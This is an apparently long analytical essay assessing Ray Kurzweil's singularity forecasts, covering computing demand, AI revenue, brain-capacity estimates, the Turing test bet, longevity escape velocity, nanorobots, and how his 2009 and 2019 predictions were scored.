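Quiggin called this a knife-edge because only an elasticity of 1 allows steady growth to continue. But small departures from 1 have gradual effects. With an elasticity anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1, spending changes by no more than a factor of two in twenty years. Quiggin thought the actual value was slightly above 1.

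*Singularity draft review* (2005) suggested a reason why the elasticity of demand for computing might stay at 1. In weather forecasting, equal steps of improvement require exponentially more computation, and many other problems might work the same way. Scaling laws have since shown that training AI is roughly such a problem. Suppose each tenfold increase in computation is worth the same amount to a customer, so that the total benefit of C units is a · ln C, where a is a constant. The customer buys computation until one more unit is worth only its price, P. That unit is worth a/C, so P = a/C. Spending, P · C, therefore equals a however cheap computing becomes, which means the elasticity is exactly 1.

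This doesn't hold if ability has thresholds. A model that can almost do an accountant's job may be worth little to an employer, while a slightly better one could save the employer an accountant's salary. A reader of Quiggin's blog made a related objection, that demand will turn out to be elastic if computers become able to take over most activities, and inelastic otherwise. On this view elasticity is a result of what computers can do, so past elasticities are a poor guide to AI that can do new kinds of work.

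Quiggin now applies the argument to AI. In October, he republished the review in *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026) as a guide to the current debate about AI and growth. In a second repost in November, he asked whether demand will grow fast enough to repay the companies building data centres. If superintelligent agents arrive, AI could take over the economy. If AI transforms only some fields, such as coding and mathematics, society will still benefit, but investors will lose most of their money. He found the second outcome slightly more plausible, citing a chart in which spending on AI output had flattened.

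### Revenue and productivity so far

Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for that quarter, twelve times as much as a year earlier. Quarterly growth fell sharply, from 144 percent to 47 percent, but at 47 percent a quarter revenue would still grow almost fivefold in a year.

OpenAI's revenue growth may have slowed more. The company's third-quarter revenue was almost three times that of a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). But Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

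None of these figures shows the elasticity of demand. Revenue can rise because lower prices attract more use or because the product improves, and AI became both cheaper and better during the year. Two flat months at one company could be due to competition or the timing of new products. A longer plateau while prices kept falling would be better evidence for Quiggin's second outcome.

Together, the two companies take in almost $120 billion a year, about 0.1 percent of world output. This is more than the $90 billion that superforecasters in Todd's review expected by the end of 2026. But it is far too little to directly change world economic growth. If their revenue tripled every year, it would reach about a quarter of today's world output in five years. Either revenue growth must slow well before then, or AI must start to replace much of what people now buy and do.

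Productivity figures show no such change yet. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that output per hour grew by between 2 and 3 percent in 2025. That is faster than from 2005 to 2019, when it grew by 18 percent in total, or about 1.1 percent a year, according to *Halfway to the Singularity*. But it is close to the average for 1950 to 1984, and many things besides AI can affect a single year's figure. *Halfway to the Singularity* also cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI will raise productivity by 16 to 33 percent over one or two decades. Even a 33 percent rise in ten years would add only about 3 percentage points to annual growth, leaving it far below Nordhaus's threshold of 20 percent.

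Slow growth in revenue would eventually slow AI. Anthropic's filing lists about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, equal to 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. If customers don't provide that money, investors will have to, or training budgets will stop growing. With flat budgets, the computation in the largest training runs would grow only as fast as chips improve and developers use them better, instead of four- to fivefold a year.

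## What futurists expect from continued growth

Kurzweil uses growth curves to predict changes to human life over the next twenty years. Each prediction also depends on an advance that growth alone doesn't guarantee, such as a treatment for ageing or a robot that fits inside a capillary.

Kurzweil gave his latest dates in an October 2025 lecture. According to MIT SHASS's *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025), he expects longevity escape velocity, when medicine adds a full year of life expectancy for each year that passes, by roughly 2032. He also expects molecule-sized robots to connect brains to the cloud in the 2030s, and human intelligence to have expanded a millionfold by 2045. In a talk that March, transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil* (2025), he repeated his prediction that human-level AI will arrive by 2029.

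| Forecast | In 2001–05 | In 2024–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI | 2029 | 2029 |
| Life expectancy gains a year every year | By 2011 | About 2032 |
| Robots working inside the brain | About 2030 | The 2030s |
| Brain maps complete enough to copy a mind | The 2020s | Mid-2040s |
| The Singularity | 2045 | 2045 |
| Growth in intelligence by then | A billionfold | A millionfold |

Kurzweil's predicted date for AI has not changed since 1999. His longevity date is now about 21 years later than in *The Singularity* (Kurzweil, 2001), where he expected to reach that point "within ten years". His date for the Singularity has not changed, but the growth in intelligence he expects is now a thousand times smaller.

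### How much computing a brain does

Kurzweil originally argued for human-level AI by comparing the price of computing with the capacity of the brain. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. *Machines of Loving Grace* reports that his 2005 book put the figure at 10^14 to 10^16 for matching the function of every brain region, and at up to 10^19 for a detailed simulation. In 2024 Kurzweil used 10^14.

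Kurzweil's 2001 forecast that $1,000 would buy the capacity of one brain by about 2023 holds under the lower estimate. The 2023 Google chip provides 1.3 × 10^14 calculations per second per $1,000, which is slightly more than one brain by the 2024 estimate but less than 1 percent of one by the 2001 estimate. The table shows when $1,000 would buy each capacity if price-performance doubled from that chip's level every 18 months (the average since 1939) or every 30 months (closer to the recent rate).

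| Capacity of the brain, in calculations per second | Doubling every 18 months | Doubling every 30 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 2023 | 2023 |
| 2 × 10^16 | 2034 | 2041 |
| 10^19 | 2047 | 2064 |
| 10^26 | 2082 | 2122 |

The last row is based on a 2008 study, coauthored by Nick Bostrom, which suggested that simulating the brain could take ten million times Kurzweil's upper figure. The estimates differ so much because nobody knows which details matter. A model that includes only the signals between neurons needs far less computing than one that also includes the chemistry inside them.

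Calculations per second may also be the wrong unit for comparing computers with the brain. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* points out that moving data between processors can take more resources than processing it, and that the number of connections has to grow faster than the number of processors. A chip that does as many calculations per second as the brain could still move far less data between its parts.

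Supercomputers passed 10^16 calculations per second in 2011, but human-level AI did not follow. Kurzweil has always said that hardware is necessary but not sufficient. He expected the software to come largely from scanning the brain and copying its methods, but developers instead trained networks on enormous amounts of text. If human-level AI arrives by 2029, as he forecast, it will have come by a different method from the one he described.

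### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

In *A wager on the Turing test* (2002), Kurzweil set out the terms of a bet with Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes their version of the Turing test before the end of 2029. The stake is $20,000, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), and the money goes to a charity of the winner's choice. Kapor argued that people draw on bodies, emotions and a lifetime of experience that a computer could not convincingly fake.

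Three judges each spend two hours exchanging text messages with each of four candidates, one computer and three people. Nobody on the human side may have machine enhancements, and any candidate may invent a life story. The computer must meet two conditions:

1. At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
2. The judges also rank the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank equals or beats those of at least two of the three people.

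The second condition is stricter than it looks, because even a perfect imitation could fail it by chance. If the judges could not tell the computer from the people and ranked the four at random, the computer would meet the condition only 56 percent of the time. Each session has at least three trials, but Kurzweil and Kapor did not specify how many the computer must win.

Computers have already passed much shorter tests. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a person and an AI model side by side. Judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time when its instructions gave it a persona. If each of the bet's judges independently had the same chance of being wrong, the computer would meet the first condition 82 percent of the time. But a judge with two hours can return to earlier answers, test for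 unusual knowledge and wait for a slip.

Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus about the bet, and in October 2025 they gave the computer an 85 percent chance of winning. Since then, AI models have become able to finish test tasks that take a person about a work week, so they are unlikely to fail a two-hour chat for lack of general ability. But imitating a person is a separate skill, and companies train their models to be helpful and to admit that they are AI. To win the bet, a model would have to hide how fast it works and how much it knows.

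Kurzweil's standard for human-level AI is now higher than the bet's. In an October 2024 interview, he said that such AI would match or beat any human at anything people can do. A model could imitate an ordinary person for two hours and still be unable to do many people's jobs, so winning the bet would not show that this larger forecast had come true.

### A year of life for every year lived

Kurzweil describes longevity as another exponential trend. He says life expectancy grew by a few days a year in the eighteenth century, a few weeks a year in the nineteenth and over a hundred days a year by 2001. In March 2025 he said that people who look after their health could get back as much as four months of life expectancy for each year they live. Business Today (2026) puts his more recent figure at about five months.

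By this reckoning, a person's remaining life expectancy, R, changes each year as follows:

R(next year) = R(this year) − 1 + g

Let g be the number of years of life expectancy that medical progress adds each year. Escape velocity is reached when g equals 1. For g to rise from five months in 2026 to twelve months in 2032, it has to grow by 16 percent a year. The table applies three assumptions to someone who has 20 years left to live in 2026. The last column uses the American record. Life expectancy at 65 in the United States rose from 13.9 years in 1950 to 19.5 in 2023, or slightly less than a month per year.

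| Year | g grows 16% a year | g stays at five months | g is one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2032 | 17.7 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
| 2040 | 23.8 | 11.8 | 7.2 |
| 2045 | 40.8 | 8.9 | 2.6 |

Kurzweil's figure for today is about five times the American record. One possible source of confusion is that a person's expected age at death rises as they survive, even if medicine doesn't improve. In recent American life tables, a man of 75 has about 11 years left on average, and a man of 80 has about 8. Surviving those five years therefore raises his expected age at death from about 86 to about 88, or almost five months per year. Any measure of medical progress has to exclude this effect.

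The historical record doesn't look exponential either. Kurzweil puts life expectancy at 35 in 1800, 40 in 1900 and nearly 80 today. Much of this sharp acceleration came from saving children. Around 1915, one American baby in ten died before its first birthday, compared with about one in 180 now. Saving a baby adds about 80 years of life, while saving an 80-year-old adds fewer than ten, and few child deaths are left to prevent.

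The optimists' best evidence comes from Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel's *Broken Limits to Life Expectancy* (2002), which found that women's life expectancy in the country where it was highest had risen by about three months a year for 160 years, repeatedly passing the ceilings that experts had proposed. But the rise was linear, and a steady three months a year would never reach the twelve months a year that escape velocity requires.

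Death rates show how much faster progress would have to be. An adult's risk of dying doubles with about every eight years of age. If medicine halves the death rate at every age in H years, a person's own risk after t years has changed by a factor of

2^(t/8 − t/H)

If death rates didn't fall, a person's risk of dying would double every eight years as they aged. The risk stays level only if death rates at every age halve every eight years, a fall of about 8 percent a year. The age-adjusted American death rate took 69 years to halve, from 1950 to 2019. At that pace, a person's risk doubles every nine years instead of every eight.

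In *Reinventing humanity*, Kurzweil cites a calculation by the nanomedicine researcher Robert Freitas that eliminating half of medically preventable conditions would extend life expectancy to 150 years or more. If that means halving the risk of death at every age, the same formula gives a gain of only about eight years. Even a 90 percent cut would add only about 27. Freitas's figure is possible only if the risk of dying also rises less steeply with age.

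Demographers make a similar point from recent data. *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (Olshansky et al., 2024) found that gains in life expectancy generally slowed from 1990 to 2019 in the longest-lived populations and the United States. It concluded that no more than about 15 percent of women and 5 percent of men were likely to reach 100 unless researchers find a way to slow ageing itself. *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* (Gefen, 2026) also describes scientists as "far from convinced" by Kurzweil.

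These data show that existing trends won't reach escape velocity without a new treatment for ageing, but they can't rule out such a treatment, which Kurzweil predicts. In *A.I. can radically lengthen your lifespan, says futurist Ray Kurzweil. Here’s how* (2024), an extract from *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he expects AI to discover the drugs and computer simulations to produce some of the safety and effectiveness data in hours instead of years. The simulations would need accurate models of the whole body, and researchers can confirm that accuracy only by comparing the models' predictions with what happens to real patients.

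Kurzweil's own example, the Covid vaccine, shows that testing a treatment can take much longer than designing it. Moderna designed its vaccine in about two days in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorize it until December, after trials. Those trials were quick because many volunteers were soon exposed to the virus. To show that a drug slows ageing, researchers would have to follow people for years, so a trial that starts now might barely finish by 2032.

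If a treatment did stop ageing, people could live very long lives without further breakthroughs. Kurzweil told an audience in 2024 that people there would live to 500, and Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024) reports his claim that the first person to reach 1,000 may already be alive. Accidents kill about one American in 1,500 each year. If they were the only cause of death, about 70 percent of people would reach 500 and half would reach 1,000. Kurzweil allows for such deaths, telling Jefferson Public Radio (2025), "I don't guarantee immortality."

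### Robots small enough for a capillary

Kurzweil sees drugs only as a way to keep people alive until the 2030s, when he expects nanorobots to repair the body from inside. This plan goes back to K. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986). Drexler noted that living cells contain molecular machines, such as the ribosomes that build proteins from genetic instructions. He proposed that engineers build similar machines from protein and use them to make a second generation out of tougher materials such as diamond. These "assemblers" would put atoms wherever a design required and could also build copies of themselves.

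Nanotechnology would grow exponentially because assemblers could copy themselves. *Machines of Loving Grace* cites an estimate by the engineer J. Storrs Hall that one kilogram of mature nanotechnology could rebuild every building, road and vehicle in the United States in a week. If all of that weighs around 100 billion tonnes, the kilogram would have to double 47 times, or about once every three and a half hours. Without copying, one assembler placing one atom per second would take half a million years to put together the roughly 16 trillion atoms in a piece of diamond the size of a red blood cell. Somebody has to build the first assembler before the doubling can begin.

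The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued that nobody could build a molecular assembler. Biological machines can't make steel or silicon crystals, and pushing two molecules together doesn't reliably cause the desired reaction. Smalley also wrote that an assembler's "fingers", made of atoms themselves, would be too fat to control every atom in a reaction and too sticky to let go of the one they held. Drexler replied that an assembler doesn't need such fingers because it could move reactive molecules into position, much as enzymes do.

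Experiments have since weakened Smalley's broadest claim. In 2003 a Japanese team used the tip of a microscope to remove single silicon atoms from a surface and put others back by mechanical force alone, but they worked slowly, on a cold surface in a vacuum, with one kind of atom. Fraser Stoddart, who won a Nobel Prize for molecular machines, rejects the idea of shrinking factory parts to that scale. Heat keeps molecules in constant motion, so a gear or robot arm that small won't behave like a large one. Stoddart expects doctors to use molecular machines eventually, but not diamond machines that copy themselves.

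Kurzweil dismissed Smalley's case as an argument that whatever doesn't exist today is impossible. This is a fair reply, but showing that something may be possible doesn't show when it will happen. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil expected that by the 2020s machines would be able to make almost any physical product. His 2001 essay predicted nanorobots around 2030, based on a trend of technology shrinking 5.6-fold in each dimension every decade.

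Current robots are well behind that schedule. In December 2025 teams led by Marc Miskin at the University of Pennsylvania and David Blaauw at the University of Michigan presented robots that can swim, sense temperature and follow a program. They measure about 200 by 300 by 50 micrometres, while a capillary is less than 10 micrometres wide. If robots like these shrank 5.6-fold per decade, they would reach the size of a blood cell around 2047 and a length of 10 nanometres, about the size of a large protein, around 2085. Kurzweil spoke of blood-cell-sized robots in 2001 and now speaks of molecule-sized ones, which are harder to build, but he has hardly changed the date.

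Power is another obstacle. The new robots run on about 75 nanowatts from tiny solar cells, which would get no light deep inside the body. If 100 billion robots, one for each neuron, were to add no more than one watt of heat to the brain, each could use only 0.01 nanowatts.

The devices closest to medical use are larger and simpler than Kurzweil's nanorobots. In 2025 a team at ETH Zurich used magnets to steer capsules through the blood vessels of pigs. The capsules, up to about two millimetres wide, dissolve to release a drug at a blood clot. They contain no computer and cannot copy themselves. They could become useful treatments without bringing Kurzweil's nanorobots much closer.

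Connecting a brain to the cloud also requires reading and changing the activity of individual neurons. Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found in 2011 that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. Neuralink's implant has about 1,000 electrodes. Going from 1,000 neurons to the brain's 86 billion would take 26 doublings, or more than 180 years at that rate. People could benefit from a link to far fewer neurons, and paralysed patients already control computers through implants. These implants require surgery, whereas Kurzweil's robots would travel through the capillaries.

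### What would make intelligence a million times greater

Kurzweil's date for the Singularity comes from a separate calculation, which AI Impacts reconstructs. In the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy 10^17 calculations per second, and the world would spend a trillion dollars a year on computing. One year's spending would then buy 10^26 calculations per second, as much as ten billion human brains at 10^16 each. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy a billion times more by the mid-2040s, so a year's new computers would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

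If price-performance keeps doubling every 18 months, a trillion dollars in 2045 will buy only about 30 times the computing capacity of all human brains, or 3,000 times with Kurzweil's newer estimate of 10^14 calculations per second per brain. Even with the newer estimate, a trillion dollars will not reach the smaller goal of a millionfold increase until about 2058.

More computing also does not necessarily bring proportionally more intelligence. *Machines of Loving Grace* cites a 2022 study that found only linear gains from exponential increases in computing in weather forecasting, protein folding, oil exploration, chess and Go. If intelligence behaves like this, a millionfold increase in computing amounts to 20 doublings, each of which adds the same modest improvement. The added computing would increase people's own intelligence only if they could connect their brains to the machines, so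 the forecast for 2045 also depends on the nanorobots.

### Copied minds and computers made of stars

Kurzweil expects people to keep backups of their minds by the mid-2040s. In 2001 he proposed sending nanorobots through the brain to record every connection between neurons, and then running the result on a computer. Researchers can already map small brains by cutting them into very thin slices, which destroys them. They mapped the 302 neurons of a worm in 1986 and the roughly 139,000 neurons of a fruit fly in 2024, so the number of neurons mapped doubled about every four years. At that pace, they would map a human brain around 2107. However, two data points are weak evidence of a trend, and better automation could speed up the work considerably.

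Even a complete map of the brain might not be enough to simulate it. The neurobiologist Michael Hendricks points out that neurons differ in their chemistry and active genes, and nobody knows how much of this a simulation must include. Kurzweil argues that neurons are already understood well enough to imitate, citing an experiment in which electronic neurons worked together with lobster neurons. The experiment shows that a few artificial neurons can fit into a circuit, but it doesn't show whether a scan can capture a person's memories.

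Kurzweil acknowledges a further problem that no technology can solve. Our atoms are constantly replaced, so he thinks a person is a pattern rather than a particular collection of matter. But if a scanner copied his pattern while he slept, he would wake up as the same man, and he would not agree to die just because a copy existed. Replacing his neurons one at a time would seem to preserve him, yet the result would be the same as copying him and destroying the original. Kurzweil leaves open whether he would survive the gradual replacement.

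In the last stage of Kurzweil's forecast, self-copying machines would travel to other stars and turn matter throughout the universe into computers, eventually reaching about 10^90 calculations per second. *Machines of Loving Grace* objects that this would amount to destroying nature. Kurzweil replies that using 0.01 percent of the available matter and energy would still provide 10^86 calculations per second. He expects a civilization to fill its surroundings within a few centuries and then expand at the speed of light or faster. No known physics allows travel faster than light, and even at light speed, three centuries of expansion would cover only a small part of our galaxy.

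### Forecasts built on a supply of machine intelligence

Hans Moravec, the roboticist whose growth equations influenced Kurzweil, relied on a similar trend in computing but expected a different outcome. Moravec estimated that a computer needs a billion instructions per second to match the retina, then scaled this up by the brain's greater mass to about 10^14. In *Robot* (1999), he forecast robots with human-level reasoning by about 2040. These robots would succeed humanity as its "mind children", so people would not have to merge with them. The estimate assumes that the rest of the brain works about as efficiently as the retina, and we can't test that assumption with data on the price of computing.

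Peter Diamandis, who founded the XPRIZE competitions, applies exponential trends to living standards. In *Abundance* (2012), he and Steven Kotler argued that technology could meet the basic needs of everyone on Earth within a generation. Diamandis now also plans around human-level AI in 2029, according to a newsletter titled *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future*. The argument for abundance works best for products that are mostly information, such as music and maps. If design and other information make up a fifth of the cost of a house, making them free lowers the price by only a fifth. Cheaper labour from robots could lower the price further, but land would still be scarce.

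Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a prediction that doesn't depend on computing continuing to improve for decades. His October 2024 essay, which shares its title with the critical chapter *Machines of Loving Grace*, assumes AI that is smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields. Once a company has trained such a system, it can run millions of copies, each working faster than a person. Amodei predicted that these copies could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years.

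The prediction's weak point is that greater intelligence may speed up only some of biology. As in chip research, the experiments that AI cannot shorten limit the overall gain. New drugs now take about ten years to get from the first human trial to approval, so trials would have to become much shorter for the prediction to hold. Amodei accepts that experiments and regulation will slow AI down, but argues that many trials take so long because the drugs barely work, and that trials of better drugs would show results sooner. That seems plausible for a cancer treatment with a dramatic effect, but less so for a drug meant to prevent disease decades later.

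Amodei also suggests that the human lifespan could double to about 150, on the grounds that life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century. Much of that increase came from fewer children dying, so it doesn't show that old people can live twice as long. AI might discover how to slow ageing, but then the forecast depends on that discovery rather than on the past trend.

Kurzweil rejects the idea of a sudden jump. In the October 2024 interview, Diamandis asked him why the Singularity would take until 2045 if AI reached human level in 2029. Kurzweil answered that progress would remain exponential and that people would need the 2030s to begin merging with AI. His timetable therefore depends on decades of continued growth, while Amodei's depends on what large numbers of AI researchers can achieve soon after they become available.

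## How earlier forecasts turned out

Kurzweil's dates for human-level AI and the Singularity are still in the future, but the dates of many of his earlier forecasts have passed. *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, published in 1999, describes life in 2009 and 2019 in enough detail to check. Kurzweil counts 86 percent of the forecasts for 2009 as right. Volunteers who rated the same forecasts judged about half that share to be right, and a second panel scored the 2019 forecasts much lower.

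### Two panels of volunteers

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, split Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to rate them. Each volunteer received the statements in random order and rated at least ten as true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. A statement counted as true if it had come true by 2011, because Kurzweil had obviously picked 2009 as a round ten years ahead. The researchers also stressed to the volunteers that a forecast had to be useful to someone making plans in 1999, not just impressive in hindsight.

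In 2020 Stuart Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019, with 105 statements and 34 volunteers, 24 of whom rated every statement.

| Rating | Forecasts for 2009 | Forecasts for 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| True | 27% | about 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | about 12% |
| Cannot decide | 11% | about 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | about 15% |
| False | 32% | about half |
| Number of ratings | 531 | 3,078 |

For 2009, 42 or 43 percent of the ratings were true or weakly true, depending on rounding, and 46 percent were false or weakly false. For 2019, about 24 percent were true or weakly true and about two thirds were false or weakly false.

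These are percentages of ratings, not of forecasts, so a statement that one volunteer calls true and another calls false adds one rating to each side. One person rated all 172 statements for 2009, supplying a third of the ratings, but weighting volunteers equally changes the results by only about one percentage point. Another group, organised through the volunteering site Youtopia, was harsher, rating 57 percent false or weakly false. Armstrong and his coauthors trust that result less because the group did not rate the statements in random order.

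The volunteers who rated the statements for 2019 agreed only moderately. On a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false), the standard deviation of the ratings for each statement averaged 0.97. It would be 0 if everyone agreed, 1.4 if the ratings were spread evenly and 2 if half the volunteers chose each extreme. The volunteers unanimously rated five statements false, all of them about lifelike virtual presence or touch at a distance. They disagreed most about whether a student's lack of a computer was "rarely an issue", which depends on what "rarely" means and which students one has in mind.

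### How Kurzweil reached 86 percent

Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, scored 147 of his own forecasts for 2009. He judged 115 correct, 12 "essentially correct" (he expected them to come true within a year or two), 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups add up to 127, or 86 percent.

Earlier that year Kurzweil had counted only 108 forecasts for 2009 in the same book and put 102 of them, or 94 percent, in the first two groups. Armstrong's team found 172 forecasts. There is no standard rule for where one forecast ends and the next begins, and the choice can raise or lower the score. Kurzweil treated a passage about intelligent highways as a single wrong forecast. Armstrong's list counted the passage's last sentence, that local roads would still be mostly conventional, as a separate forecast, which was easy to get right. Kurzweil split another sentence in two,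 scoring the claim that virtually all communication would be encrypted as partially correct and the claim that governments would have the keys as correct.

Kurzweil's assessment of his forecasts differs most from the volunteers' on outright failures. He found 2 percent of his forecasts wrong, while 32 percent of the volunteers' ratings were plain "false". Generosity about dates cannot explain most of the gap, because the volunteers also accepted anything that had come true by 2011. Different ways of counting cannot explain most of it either, because Kurzweil's score is still 78 percent without the 12 forecasts he called essentially correct.

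### "Available" and "common"

Much of the disagreement is about how many people must use a technology for a forecast to count as correct. Kurzweil predicted that people in 2009 would commonly use telephones that translate speech between many pairs of languages. He scored this forecast as essentially correct, arguing that "commonly used" does not mean ubiquitous. His main evidence was Jibbigo, an iPhone app that launched in October 2009 with Spanish and English and added three more languages in 2010. Based on the same app, he scored a similar forecast, that hearing people would commonly use translating machines, as fully correct.

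The journalist John Rennie criticized this way of scoring in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010). One example was Kurzweil's forecast that three-dimensional chips would be in common use by 2009. Kurzweil counted it as correct because makers of image sensors and some other components already stacked their circuits. Rennie replied that such chips were a niche product, and cited a market survey that expected them to reach a quarter of the memory market by 2015 but only about 6 percent of the market for other chips. Kurzweil's own discussion includes a similar 6 percent forecast. Manufacturers did later adopt stacking on a large scale, so the forecast was early.

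The forecast about glasses was weaker. Kurzweil wrote only that displays built into eyeglasses "are also used", with a tiny laser that projects images onto the retina. He later pointed to equipment used by the US Army and to Japanese products, and correctly noted that he had never said such displays would be common. But a few hundred pairs would satisfy a forecast like this. Microvision, one of the companies he cites, had been working on retinal displays since 1993, so the forecast nearly described what already existed in 1999.

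Kurzweil also gave himself partial credit when he forecast a definite quantity and was wrong. He had written that people would create most text by dictation. In 2010 he conceded that they did not, but called the forecast partially correct because dictation apps had just become popular. "False" would have been more accurate, because "most" sets a clear threshold and dictation had not reached it.

Kurzweil forecast that supercomputers would reach 20 million billion calculations per second by 2009. The IBM machine he cites ran at a little over one million billion, but he scored the forecast as essentially correct because IBM planned to start a machine with the forecast speed in 2012. On an exponential trend, a 20-fold shortfall is a delay of only a few years. That error is small for someone who wants a rough arrival date, but a laboratory that had planned its 2009 research around the forecast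 would have had about a twentieth of the computing it needed.

Rennie's broader complaint was that loose wording makes forecasts nearly impossible to refute. In 2005 Kurzweil told an audience that computers would "disappear" by 2010. This was false if taken literally, but if he meant that phones and other small devices would take over many of a computer's tasks, that had already begun when he spoke, since smartphones were on sale by 2002.

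Kurzweil replied that his critics picked out a few misses and ignored the majority of his forecasts, which were correct. This was a fair answer to the blogger Michael Anissimov, who had listed seven doubtful forecasts, but it does not apply to Armstrong's panels, whose lists covered the whole set. Kurzweil also objected to Rennie's article. According to an editor's note, he emphasized the word "foolproof", which an editor at the magazine had inserted by mistake.

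Kurzweil's best argument is that his critics say his forecasts are decades or centuries off, or will never come true, rather than a few years early. He writes that if a computer passes the Turing test in 2033, Mitchell Kapor will win their bet but Kurzweil's vision of the future will still have been the right one. This argument is reasonable if the question is whether something will happen at all. But Kurzweil also says he began studying these trends because most inventions fail through bad timing, and by that standard a delay of several years is a serious error. Rennie made the same point about any company that entered the market in 1999 with a product that relied on automatic translation.

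### Devices, habits, medicine and society

The forecasts did not fail evenly across subjects. The table gives examples, with the year for which Kurzweil made each forecast.

| Subject | Largely right | Late or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | Thin, light portable computers with wireless connections (2009) | Circuits made of carbon nanotubes (2019) |
| Everyday use | Buying music and books as downloads (2009) | Dictating most text (2009) |
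| Medicine | Much wider use of noninvasive imaging (2009) | Life expectancy rising by over a year every year (2011) |
| Society | Privacy as a major political issue (2019) | Economists welcoming falling prices (2009) |

Kurzweil's forecasts were most accurate for devices that needed only smaller and cheaper versions of existing electronics. They were less reliable when they required a new material, and his formula for the price-performance of computing later proved very inaccurate.

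For a forecast of everyday use to come true, people must also prefer the new technology to what they already do. Two of the forecasts for 2019 were that most teaching and most meetings would take place at a distance. Both were false in 2019 and roughly true a year later, because of the pandemic. The software had been good enough for years, and most pupils returned to their classrooms once they could. Trends in computing would not have helped a forecaster predict either the move to remote teaching and meetings or the return to classrooms.

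Kurzweil predicted that bioengineered treatments would have reduced deaths from cancer and heart disease by 2009. He scored this as correct because the American death rate from cancer fell by 11 percent between 1999 and 2007, and the rate from heart disease fell by 19 percent between 1999 and 2006. But he credits much of the improvement to better imaging and to drugs for cholesterol and blood pressure, only some of which he counts as early bioengineering. He adds that the effects of the new genetic cancer drugs would show up only in later statistics. His figures therefore don't show that bioengineering was the main reason for the decline.

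The two forecasts for 2019 that the volunteers rated best were about society. The forecast that the human underclass would still be an issue had the best average rating, 1.3. The forecast that people would use very strong encryption and yet have nearly every move stored in a database somewhere was second, at 1.4. The encryption and database forecast was far from obvious in 1999. The underclass forecast does not support a theory of accelerating technology, because it predicts that an old problem will persist.

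Kurzweil also counted as correct his forecast that the ten years up to 2009 would bring continuous economic expansion and prosperity, "despite occasional corrections". The forecast holds only if the worst financial crisis since the 1930s counts as one of those corrections. By the figures he cites, American output per person grew by about 9 percent over the ten years, or less than 1 percent a year.

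### The misses as they look in 2026

Some forecasts that failed on their original dates have since come true, at least in part.

| Forecast | Due | Situation in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones that translate conversations, in common use | 2009 | Leading phone makers include live translation of calls | About 15 years late |
| People form relationships with automated personalities | 2019 | Companion apps have millions of users | A few years late |
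| Neural networks and genetic algorithms do most computing | 2019 | Probably true of neural networks, but not of genetic algorithms | Half right, late |
| Speech and gesture are the main ways to use a computer | 2019 | Computers converse well, but people still type most of their work | Ability late, habit wrong so far |
| Displays in glasses are a main way to communicate | 2019 | Shops sell them, but few people own a pair | Wrong so far |
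| Electronic memory has fully replaced spinning disks | 2019 | Data centres still buy hard disks in large numbers | Wrong so far |
| Convincing touch at a distance is widely available | 2019 | No such product exists | Wrong so far |

Two of these results depend on wording. The forecast about relationships was only that people would be "beginning" to have them, and a generous judge could have counted it as correct in 2019, when the first companion apps already had devoted users. The forecast about speech and gesture also looks much more accurate if "gesture" includes swiping on a touchscreen.

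Kurzweil's forecasts about software have been more accurate than those about materials and biology. Among the forecasts that came true late, the most impressive are those about conversation and translation by computer. In 1999, speech recognition made frequent mistakes, and few researchers expected neural networks to dominate the field.

Kurzweil's forecast of intelligent highways was wrong about the method as well as the date. He expected cars to lock onto sensors in the road by 2009, and later judged that he was off by about ten years. Driverless taxis now operate in several American cities, but they carry their own sensors, and the largest operator, Waymo, served city streets for years before it took passengers onto highways. A government that had acted on the forecast would have spent money on highway sensors that these taxis don't use.

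Neither adding a fixed delay to Kurzweil's forecasts nor doubling the time he allowed makes them fit the table. Some readers have suggested that he is right but ten years early, or that everything takes twice as long as he thinks. Both rules move the forecasts due in 2009 to 2019, but the first moves those due in 2019 to 2029 and the second moves them to 2039. Phone translation took about 25 years instead of ten, companions perhaps 24 instead of 20, and nanotube circuits may never arrive.

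Rescoring predictions later also favours the forecaster, because most of them stay true once they come true. The score therefore tends to rise over time even if the original dates were guesses.

### The missing comparison

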